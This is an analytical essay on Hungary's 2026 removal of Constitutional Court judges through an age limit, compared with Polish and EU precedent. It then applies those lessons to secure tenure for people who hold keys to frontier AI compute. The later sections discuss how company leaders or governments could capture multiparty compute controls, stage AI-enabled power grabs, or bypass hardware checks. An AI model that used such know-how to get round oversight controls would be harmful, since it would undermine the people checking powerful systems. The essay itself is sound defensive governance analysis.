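Magyar argued that the heads of the independent institutions owed their posts to Fidesz and had stopped acting as a check on it. He told voters during the campaign that he would remove them, and after his victory he asked them to resign by the end of May. His government also said some constitutional rules needed to change urgently, before the longer work on a new constitution could begin.

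The election result is a weaker argument for removing judges than it sounds. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote. Fidesz's result in 2022 was almost the same, with 67.8% of the seats from 54% of the vote. If a majority of this size were enough to justify removing judges, it would also have justified Orbán's removals. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it.

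A better argument is that the Constitutional Court could annul laws the new government needed to recover misappropriated public money and unlock EU funding, as Drinóczi wrote in *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* in May 2026. She also argued that the court's rulings on electoral law had helped Fidesz entrench itself. In Poland, officeholders from the previous era had already obstructed such reforms.

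However, removal was less necessary in Hungary than in Poland, because Magyar can write a measure into the Fundamental Law if the court strikes it down. The Hungarian court could therefore delay the government more easily than defeat it. Fidesz often amended the Fundamental Law in this way, but doing so repeatedly would be a bad way to govern.

The Helsinki Committee accepts that removing the judges could be justified. In its view, irremovability protects judges so that they can check the government, and it loses its purpose if they persistently fail to do so. The committee relies on a Venice Commission opinion of March 2026 about Poland's contested judges, which allows a state to set irremovability aside under certain conditions:

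- The state gives clear and public reasons.
- It consults experts and the public widely beforehand.
- It does not cause disproportionate harm to the people it removes.
- An independent procedure selects their successors.

The amendment did poorly on most of these conditions. The consultation lasted five days. The official explanation for the age limit essentially repeated the text of the rule and contained nothing about what was wrong with the court. The committee warned that a future majority could more easily cite an unexplained removal as a precedent. Parliament elected the successors by the same two-thirds vote that Fidesz had used, without new rules to give the opposition a real say.

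The committee also objected to using age to decide who should leave. In its view, the problem was that Fidesz had changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges alone, which has nothing to do with their age. For example, the amendment left Tünde Handó, the former head of the National Judicial Office, on the Constitutional Court because she will not reach 70 before her term ends.

The committee instead wanted to end the terms of all judges whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition involvement, and keep those chosen by consensus between government and opposition. The removed judges could have applied again under new rules that gave the opposition a genuine role. Fazekas and colleagues repeated this criticism after parliament adopted the amendment. Their criterion fits the stated aim much better than age does. But it would also have emptied more seats at once, so the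 outcome would have depended on whether Tisza was willing to share the choice of successors with the opposition.

Drinóczi proposed assessing each judge individually, based on how parliament selected her and what she had written in important cases. The committee considers such assessments unavoidably subjective. A more basic problem is that a judge would lose her post because of her rulings. Even if those rulings were bad, the remaining judges would learn that a future majority might examine theirs too. An age limit at least does not depend on how anyone has ruled, although it is a poor guide to which appointments were improper.

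The amendment treats the presidents of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office differently, by letting judges propose their removal. Magyar's government indicated that parliament could recall a president if two-thirds of the judges voting supported it. Fazekas and colleagues call this highly dysfunctional, because a president might stay in office even if most judges voted against him. They would have preferred to end the Kúria president's term directly, since parliament had elected him under tailor-made legislation, although the judiciary clearly opposed him and he had almost no experience as a judge.

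Human Rights Watch agrees that the new government has a mandate to undo the stacking of state institutions with Fidesz loyalists, but says the plan lacked due process safeguards and resembled the changes of 2011. The method and haste were similar, but the amendment removed four judges rather than more than 200, and its age limit of 70 is common across Europe.

Fidesz made similar objections in stronger terms. Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) quotes Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz member of parliament, as calling the measures tailor-made, retroactive and an act of political revenge. "Retroactive" is not quite accurate, because the age limit ended terms from a future date and did not affect the judges' earlier decisions. But it did take away years they had been entitled to serve. Fidesz has little credibility on this principle because it did the same to ordinary judges, though that does not make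 the objection wrong.

The Venice Commission had not adopted an opinion on the amendment by late November 2026. On 29 May, Tamás Sulyok, then President of the Republic, had asked the Commission for advice after Magyar repeatedly called on him to resign. On 13 July, the day of the vote, Sulyok's office announced that the Commission would no longer treat his request as urgent and would consider it in October, according to Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026). The amendment ended Sulyok's term six days later.

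A delegation from the Commission came to Budapest at the end of October. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) reports that Fidesz gave it a legal analysis arguing that ending five judges' terms early raised serious questions about the court's independence. Sereg's *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* (2026) reports that the government had submitted questions too, and that the Commission would take up both sets at its session on 11 and 12 December. Even a critical opinion would come more than three months after the judges had left, and it would not bind Hungary.

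### Why the Constitutional Court rejected the challenges

In August 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected petitions against several parts of the amendment. It did not decide whether the age limit was compatible with judicial independence because it held that it had no power to examine that question. Fidesz itself had created this limit on the court's powers, in a dispute that began with the transitional provisions of 2011.

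Parliament had declared those provisions part of the constitution, but in December 2012 the court examined whether they really were and annulled some of them. Fidesz responded in 2013 with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote many of the contested provisions into the Fundamental Law. It also limited the court to checking whether parliament had followed the correct procedure when adopting an amendment. The court accepted this limit the same year, in a case about the Fourth Amendment itself. Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), also by Drinóczi, traces these steps. She recalls that a dissenting judge, András Bragyova, thought the court should have applied the constitution as it stood before the change.

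In 2026 the petitioners tried to avoid the 2013 rule. They argued that the court first had to decide whether the new provisions were constitutional norms, since parliament could not turn an ordinary political decision into constitutional law by calling it an amendment. The court answered that it could not judge how general a provision was, what purpose it served or when it took effect without examining its content, which the rule forbade.

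The three dissenters were Handó, Attila Horváth and Polt, whose own term was about to end. According to Drinóczi, Polt accepted that the majority's reading of the rule was possible but wanted the court to develop its case law, as it had in 2012. Horváth also relied on Hungary's historical constitution, as Péter Paczolay had in 2012.

Some judges in the majority also disliked the amendment. András Patyi said he doubted parts of it as a scholar but lacked the power to review them as a judge. Balázs Schanda criticised the treatment of the sitting constitutional judges but still voted to reject the petitions.

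Drinóczi thinks the majority chose the convenient option, because a ruling on the merits would have forced it to address what the Orbán government had been and what role the court had played. This may be true, but the decisions are also evidence that these judges did not simply serve Fidesz. Most of them had joined the court under Fidesz, and they still applied its rule in favour of its opponents, though the text of the rule left them little room to do otherwise.

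Péter Hack, an emeritus law professor in Budapest, says in Infostart's *Ezért nem semmisíthette meg az Alkotmánybíróság az alaptörvény-módosítást* (2026) that no Hungarian court can stop a two-thirds majority from putting whatever it wants into the constitution, provided it follows the correct procedure. Only the Court of Justice or the European Court of Human Rights could reach a different conclusion. Ordinary judges had more protection in 2012, when the Constitutional Court could still annul the statute that retired them.

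### The Court of Justice's test applied to the amendment

The Court of Justice has not ruled on the amendment, but its judgments on the earlier Hungarian and Polish laws give a fairly clear idea of what it would examine.

Because the age limit covers sitting judges, Hungary would have to justify it. The limit removed four of fifteen judges at once (27%), a smaller share than the Polish law could have removed from the Supreme Court. Like Poland, Hungary could not defend the change by pointing to its constitution.

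Restoring an old guarantee of independence is a legitimate aim, and it would justify a limit of 70 for judges elected in future. But it does not explain why the limit had to apply immediately to sitting judges. As in the Polish case, there are also signs that the limit was meant to remove particular people, since the Prime Minister had publicly demanded that Polt resign.

Hungary could respond that it always aimed to remove appointees of a captured system, and that this aim is proper. But the age limit does not suit that aim. It left nine of the previous majority's appointees in place and would have removed a 71-year-old judge whom all parties had supported. The Court found a similar mismatch between aim and means in Hungary's 2011 law.

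The judges left 50 days after parliament adopted the amendment and 71 days after the government published the draft. The ordinary judges who left in 2012 had more notice, and the Court still considered it inadequate. Hungary also could not argue, as Poland did for some of its judges, that the new limit matched the terms on which they had joined, because all the constitutional judges had joined after Fidesz abolished the age limit. They could serve twelve years at most, so everyone in office in July 2026 had joined in 2014 or later.

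Under the amendment, nobody can grant a judge permission to stay past the age limit, so judges have no reason to seek a politician's favour in order to keep their posts. On this point the amendment is as good as Hungary's 2011 law and far better than Poland's.

**Review.** There are no refusals for a court to review, and the four judges could not challenge the end of their terms on its merits anywhere in Hungary. They might have a case in Strasbourg, as the Polish judges in *Pająk* did. The complaint to Strasbourg that Fidesz announced in November concerns the limit on parliamentary service, not the judges.

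The amendment would therefore probably fail if the Court of Justice applied the test in the usual way. The lack of a transition might be enough by itself, as it was one of the main faults in both earlier cases. A law that applied the limit of 70 only to new judges would pass easily, but it would not have removed anyone already in office.

It is less certain that the Court of Justice would apply the test unchanged to a constitutional court, but it would probably accept that the duty to protect independence applies to Hungary's Constitutional Court. The duty covers courts that may rule on EU law. Hungary's Constitutional Court hears complaints against ordinary courts' judgments, and its 2016 ruling on constitutional identity concerned the limits of EU law in Hungary. The Court of Justice also assessed the independence of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in 2025.

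It is harder to predict what the duty requires. Politicians choose constitutional judges for fixed terms, so these judges have always been closer to politics than ordinary judges. Drinóczi argues that European standards need adapting for them. She also points to signs that the Court may take more account of context. In case C-225/24, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta wrote that reforms cannot be judged in isolation from earlier democratic backsliding. In April 2026, the Court held in a case against Hungary that Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the EU's founding values, is legally enforceable.

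These developments might help a government that removes judges in order to restore a court's independence. But no European court had formally found that Hungary's Constitutional Court lacked independence, so Hungary would have to prove this itself, and its explanatory memorandum contained no argument for it. Drinóczi's own criterion of individual assessment would also count against the amendment, because an age limit removes judges without assessing them individually.

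The European Commission would also have to bring the case, and Hidvéghi claims that it prefers the new government and overlooks that government's breaches. Whatever the Commission's motives, the four judges were replaced two weeks after they left, which already made their return unlikely.

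## Protecting the tenure of AI compute keyholders

The people who run a frontier AI project could use a general rule to remove keyholders they dislike, as the Hungarian and Polish parliaments used one to remove judges. Nobody has yet built a keyholder system for the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run the most capable AI models, so its designers can still write the tenure rules before anyone wants to remove a particular keyholder.

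### Proposals for shared control of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists "multiparty control" of risky training runs among the ways to enforce rules on AI. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes more computation than any other part of development. The paper argues that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models, because a chip's owner can deny others access to it, but nobody can reliably take back a copied file.

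The 19 co-authors disagreed about which of their mechanisms, if any, would be desirable. They warned that controls on compute could themselves concentrate power, and that small design details could decide whether a policy did more good than harm. They recommended substantive and procedural safeguards for every control. Secure tenure for keyholders would be one such safeguard.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the people in charge. It warns that senior officials in an AI project or a government could gain exclusive access to superhuman capabilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, then increase their power until they could stage a coup. Among other measures, it recommends that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share frontier systems with several stakeholders.

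Keyholders could help enforce such rules, because leaders would have to persuade people outside their control before starting a specified use. But a project's leaders usually decide who works there. If they can also dismiss the keyholders, requiring their approval offers little protection against the people most able to misuse the system.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a related idea called model locking. Chips encrypt a model during training, and nobody can deploy or transfer it without a decryption key from a central or multilateral body. This could delay a release, but it would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally, which is the danger Davidson and his co-authors describe. Keyholders would therefore have to approve certain uses inside the company as well as training and release.

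*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews several versions of multiparty control, including one in which training starts only when every required party has cryptographically signed the request. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, also proposes that all parties approve a large training run before it begins. No prototype exists, and developers would still have to work out how to manage the keys, what to do when a signatory does not respond, and how much delay the approvals would cause. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, so there is unlikely to be an agreed rule on how they leave.

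A cryptographic signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved a particular request. The hardware would keep a list of valid keys and would not start without enough signatures from those keys. A judge loses her power when other officials stop treating her as a judge, but whoever controls the list could remove a keyholder by deleting her key, whatever her contract says.

### Nine keyholders and six approvals

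Suppose a developer needs the approval of six out of nine keyholders for certain uses of its compute. Four of them are loyal to the company's leadership and five are independent, so the leadership has to persuade two of the five. The company then adopts a retirement age that three of the independents have already passed, which leaves six keyholders, four of them loyal.

The effect depends on the approval threshold and on who fills the empty seats:

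- If the seats stay empty and the threshold stays at six, everyone still serving must agree. The four loyal keyholders cannot act alone, and each of the two remaining independents has a veto. The leadership is worse off than before.
- If the threshold is two-thirds of those serving, it falls from six to four. The leadership no longer needs anyone else.
- If the leadership fills the three seats, it holds seven keys, one more than it needs.

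"Six approvals" and "two-thirds of those serving" mean the same thing on the day the company adopts them. They diverge as independents leave and nobody replaces them:

| Independents removed | Keyholders left | Independents needed if the threshold is six | Independents needed if the threshold is two-thirds of those serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
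| 2 | 7 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 of 2 | None |

A fixed threshold also has a weakness: the leadership could create new seats, as Poland's President could on the Supreme Court. Two more loyal keyholders would give it six of eleven keys. Under the two-thirds rule, it would need six more, giving it ten of fifteen. The rules should therefore fix both the number of approvals and the number of seats.

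This calculation assumes that the remaining independents are as willing to refuse as before, but they may be less willing after seeing three colleagues lose their posts.

### Setting the terms in advance

Changes to eligibility should apply only to keyholders appointed after the change. This is stricter than the EU rule for sitting judges, which allows a gradual change. But a body of nine is so small that even a gradual change could shift its majority. Waiting for the current terms to end also does little harm if they are reasonably short.

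The restriction has to cover every condition of service. András Baka lost the presidency of Hungary's Supreme Court when parliament renamed the court, and Csaba Hende lost his seat on the Constitutional Court because of a limit on service in parliament. A developer or government could instead require keyholders to hold a higher security clearance, live in a particular country or give up other work. It could also dissolve the body and set up a nearly identical one. Some of these changes might be sensible, but they can take effect when the next keyholder is appointed.

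Nobody should have discretion to extend a keyholder's tenure. A keyholder who hoped for an extension would have a reason to please whoever could grant it, like the Polish judges who depended on the President. A renewable term would give her the same reason, at least if the leadership decided on renewals. A single fixed term avoids this. If experienced keyholders are scarce, the rules can let every keyholder who meets the same objective condition stay longer, as Poland's 2002 law did for judges in good health.

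The number of seats and the threshold need protection too. The Polish parliament lowered the number of judges required to start choosing a new First President, and a similar amendment could override any number set in a keyholder agreement. Changing the threshold should therefore require at least as many approvals as the uses it controls do. In the example, the leadership would need two independents' agreement to lower the threshold, as it would for the use itself.

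### While a removal is under review

A disputed removal should not take effect, and the keyholder's key should keep working, until the review ends. The interim order in the Polish case suspended the retirements, but Hungary's judges had no such protection.

The Polish order depended on the European Commission asking for it and the Court of Justice agreeing. For keyholders, the suspension of a removal should be automatic. The hardware could enforce it by blocking the deletion of a key until an outside reviewer has signed the deletion, so nobody would have to persuade the leadership to obey.

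Nobody should replace the keyholder during the review. Otherwise she could win and still find her post taken, as most of Hungary's court leaders did. If the disputed key still works, there is no vacancy to fill, but the leadership might try to name a deputy or an acting keyholder. The rules should forbid this too, because in the example two such appointments would give the leadership six keys.

If a keyholder wins her case, she should return to her post by default. Many of the Hungarian judges took a year's pay instead of returning. Compensation may be fair to the person who lost her job, but it doesn't help the people her refusal would have protected. For a large AI developer, a year's pay for three people would also be a trivial price for control of its compute. The contract should not let the company pay a keyholder instead of reinstating her, and it should not reward keyholders for leaving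 early.

A keyholder's removal needs an outside reviewer who is independent of the company's leadership. When Poland's Supreme Court judges suspended the retirement law themselves, the President ignored them, and Hungary's Constitutional Court could not examine the content of the amendment that removed four of its members. The reviewer should be able to ask why the company changed a rule, as well as whether it followed the correct procedure.

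One possibility is a small panel of retired judges or arbitrators, chosen by several organisations. Any keyholder should be able to bring a case to it herself, because there may be no equivalent of the European Commission to bring one for her.

### Removing an unfit keyholder

Some keyholders will have to be removed, for example because they become too ill to serve, take a bribe or start approving requests without reading them. The accepted reasons for removing judges, incapacity and serious breach of duty, would cover these cases.

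A stolen key has to stop working at once, even if the keyholder did nothing wrong, but she should receive a new one and keep her post. If there is evidence that she herself is compromised, the reviewer could block her key for a few days while it investigates.

Blocking a key in this way is much less dangerous than replacing the keyholder, provided the threshold stays the same, because a false accusation could then stop an approval but not produce one. If the leadership falsely accused three independents and the reviewer blocked their keys, the leadership would still need both of the remaining independents.

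The US Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) offers a useful standard for removal itself. In August 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, saying she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements. The governors serve staggered fourteen-year terms, and the President can remove them only "for cause". A lower court ordered that Cook remain in office while her case continued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four.

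The majority did not fully define "cause", but it set a substantial threshold that depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. It also distinguished removing a governor for real unfitness from removing one to get a "more congenial" replacement. If any past misstep justified removal, governors would have that in mind when they voted. The same reasoning applies to a keyholder, because a hostile leadership could search the keyholder's personal finances and past statements for a misstep.

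Cook was also entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that an exchange of written materials might be enough. A procedure like this could take days rather than months, so treating keyholders fairly need not keep an unfit one in place for long.

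### Existing keyholders and trustees

A small group of people already holds keys to part of the internet. The domain name system translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use, and a cryptographic key at its root lets computers detect forged answers. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, asks outside volunteers to take part in using this key. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* sets out their duties and terms of service. (IANA is the part of ICANN's operation that manages the root.)

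Fourteen cryptographic officers help activate the device that stores the key and confirm that each signing ceremony follows the rules. Seven other representatives hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup after a catastrophe. None of them may come from the organisations that manage the root. They receive no salary, but they can claim travel support and a stipend.

The officers' tenure is not very secure. Those who have served for more than five years can face mandatory retirement on a schedule that IANA sets. IANA can also dismiss an officer who fails to attend at least one ceremony a year. The criteria mention no appeal.

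They do limit how quickly IANA can change the group. At each regular ceremony, IANA replaces at most one officer because of length of service, normally starting with the longest-serving, so retiring three this way would take at least three ceremonies. An officer who resigns is expected to stay on until her replacement takes over at a ceremony, so there should be no gap. Reserves are available to fill vacancies.

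ICANN announced eight new representatives in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). Naming several people at once does not break the limit, because they can wait in the reserve pool until an officer leaves.

AI developers could copy the slow rotation and the reserves, but they could not safely copy IANA's discretion over who serves. The root's officers help carry out a routine procedure and vouch for it. They do not judge whether anyone's plans are dangerous, so IANA has little reason to prefer one officer's opinions to another's. The leaders of an AI project, however, would have a strong reason to replace a keyholder who kept refusing to approve their plans.

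Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors but hold no keys to its compute. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2023 that the trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, and that they would eventually elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

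Letting the trustees choose their successors prevents the leadership from filling the empty seats and holding seven keys. Terms last only one year, but a trustee who wants to continue has to convince her fellow trustees rather than the company's executives. The weak point is the shareholders' power to override the trustees' protections. Fidesz could override almost any protection for judges because it had two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and a similar bloc of shareholders could do the same to the trustees. The security the trust provides therefore depends on who owns the shares and how easily they could unite.

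### Keyholders who are US federal officers

Congress might prefer to create keyholders by law and make them federal officers. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the US Supreme Court made it much harder to protect such officers from removal by the President.

The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the President to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege any of the three legal grounds. Slaughter sued, and a district court ruled that she should be able to keep working.

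On 29 June 2026, the same day as its decision on Cook, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter. It held that the US constitution gives all executive power to the President, and that he must be able to remove at will the officers who use it on his behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in court, so its commissioners clearly exercise executive power. The majority also overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection from removal at will.

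The majority's main argument was that if officers can ignore the President, voters do not know whom to blame for the officers' decisions and cannot remove them. This is a serious objection to secure tenure for keyholders too, because unelected keyholders could block a government's plans. But keyholders are supposed to check the leadership, and they cannot do so if the leadership can dismiss them for refusing. The same court accepted a similar argument for the Federal Reserve, whose independence it traced to the first national banks.

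A keyholder who decides under a federal law whether a company may use its compute would probably be exercising executive power. According to the majority in *Slaughter*, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. This would be even clearer if the government owned the compute. If the keyholders do exercise executive power, a President could remove all nine without giving a reason.

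The court did not define the limits of executive power or decide whether Congress may protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices might look for precedents from the country's founding era when they consider other officials. The Federal Reserve had the early national banks as a precedent, but AI keyholders have no obvious equivalent.

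A keyholder law could also turn out worse than no law. The majority pointed out that in earlier cases the court struck out the invalid protection from removal and left the rest of the law in force. If it did this to a keyholder law, six federal officers could still authorise dangerous uses of compute, but the President could remove any of them at will. Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the related problem in his separate opinion that Congress gave independent agencies broad powers on the assumption that the President would not control them, and now he effectively does.

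Congress could try to prevent this by stating that the keyholders lose their power to approve anything if a court strikes down their tenure protection. The specified uses would then remain prohibited until Congress passed a new law. This would remove the reward for challenging the protection, but it would also stop legitimate uses.

Federal keyholders could not rely on interim protection either. The Supreme Court let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit, but it had earlier blocked the order that let Slaughter do the same. In *Trump v. Wilcox*, which concerned members of two other agencies, the Court considered it more harmful to let a removed officer keep exercising executive power than to keep a wrongly removed officer from her duties. The Congressional Research Service describes the results of requests for interim protection as mixed. A federal keyholder might therefore lose her key on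 the day of her dismissal, even if she later won her lawsuit.

Requiring a fixed number of approvals would still help. Dismissing keyholders does not produce approvals, so the President would have to fill at least some of the empty seats to reach that number. Congress could require the Senate to confirm each successor. How much this helps depends on whether the Senate is willing to reject nominees.

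The alternative is to choose keyholders who are not federal officers. The ruling concerns people who exercise the President's power, so a company could still promise private individuals secure tenure by contract. Several governments could also each appoint some of the keyholders, so that no single president or parliament could dismiss them all. Congress may still create independent bodies to assist with its own work, but these can only investigate and report. Since they cannot enforce the law, they could warn about a dangerous use of compute but not stop it.

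### What secure tenure costs

Secure tenure can lead to deadlock. Suppose each of the nine keyholders can be reached on 90% of days, independently of the others. At least six would be available on 99% of days. If all nine had to sign, they could approve something on only 39% of days. If three seats were empty and the threshold stayed at six, approval would be possible on only 53% of days, even if everyone agreed on what to approve.

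Delaying a dangerous use of compute does little harm if the use can wait. But a developer might need compute urgently to stop an attack on its own systems. The list of uses that require approval should therefore be short and exclude routine defensive work.

When a keyholder dies, falls ill or resigns, a replacement should take over quickly, and the leadership should have no say in who it is. The organisations that appoint the keyholders could agree in advance on an ordered list of reserves, and the next person on it would take over automatically. The leadership would then gain nothing by driving a keyholder out, unless it preferred the next reserve.

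Entrenchment is a harder problem, because tenure rules protect whoever is in office. In the example, they protect the four loyal keyholders as much as the five independents. If the leadership had chosen six of the original nine, the rules would secure its control. Tenure also makes bribing a keyholder more worthwhile, since the briber can expect her cooperation for the rest of her term.

The new governments in Poland and Hungary faced this problem. Poland's government has so far had to tolerate the contested judges, while Hungary's used an age limit to remove some of its predecessor's appointees. An AI company with badly chosen keyholders would similarly have to either tolerate them or weaken the protection of all keyholders.

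Careful appointments can reduce this risk. Several organisations should choose the keyholders, and no single organisation should control six seats. Staggered terms would also help. If the keyholders served for nine years and one seat became vacant each year, a leadership that gained control of appointments would need at least two years to add two loyal keyholders to its four, and possibly longer if loyal keyholders' terms ended first. But staggering only delays capture, as reinstatement did at Poland's Supreme Court.

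Replacing a whole group of keyholders might still be justified, for instance if the company had secretly chosen all of them. The outside reviewer could allow the replacement under conditions like those the Venice Commission set for Poland's contested judges, including public reasons and an independent choice of successors. The reviewer should keep the threshold at six throughout the transition, so that the company cannot use it to approve anything on its own.

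### Enforcing the rules against an AI developer

No institution has the same power over an AI developer that the Court of Justice had over Poland. Poland had accepted that court's authority by joining the EU, and the Commission had the right and the staff to bring a case. A keyholder would usually have to sue under her contract in a national court. Courts often award money for wrongful dismissal instead of ordering reinstatement, so she could, like the Hungarian judges, receive compensation but not get her post back.

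Voluntary commitments would not fill this gap. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might notice that a company had removed its keyholders, but the keyholders could not enforce a similarly voluntary promise of tenure in court.

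Keyholders would also have fewer allies than the Polish judges, who had public support and a court leadership that called them back to work. Keyholders might work under confidentiality agreements, and few people would know if one refused a request. The company should therefore have to announce every removal and every change to the rules, even when the request is secret.

The biggest difference between the judges' situation and the keyholders' is speed, and protection that begins only after a court has acted may come too late for keyholders. Even the Polish interim order took 17 days, whereas leaders who briefly held six valid keys could authorise a dangerous use within minutes. Polish judges could return to their court and hear new cases, but no reviewer could recall a model that someone had already copied or used to gain power.

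Automatic suspension is meant to solve this problem. If the hardware does not accept a new list of keys until the reviewer has signed it, the leadership cannot gain six keys before the review is complete. In this respect, keyholders could be safer than judges, whose protection depends on officials obeying a court.

That advantage exists only if the leadership cannot bypass the hardware. If a company can replace the software on its chips, or move the work to chips without the controls, it can avoid the keyholders' approval without retiring anyone, and the tenure rules are of no use. Nobody can know how difficult this would be until somebody builds a working system and outsiders test it.
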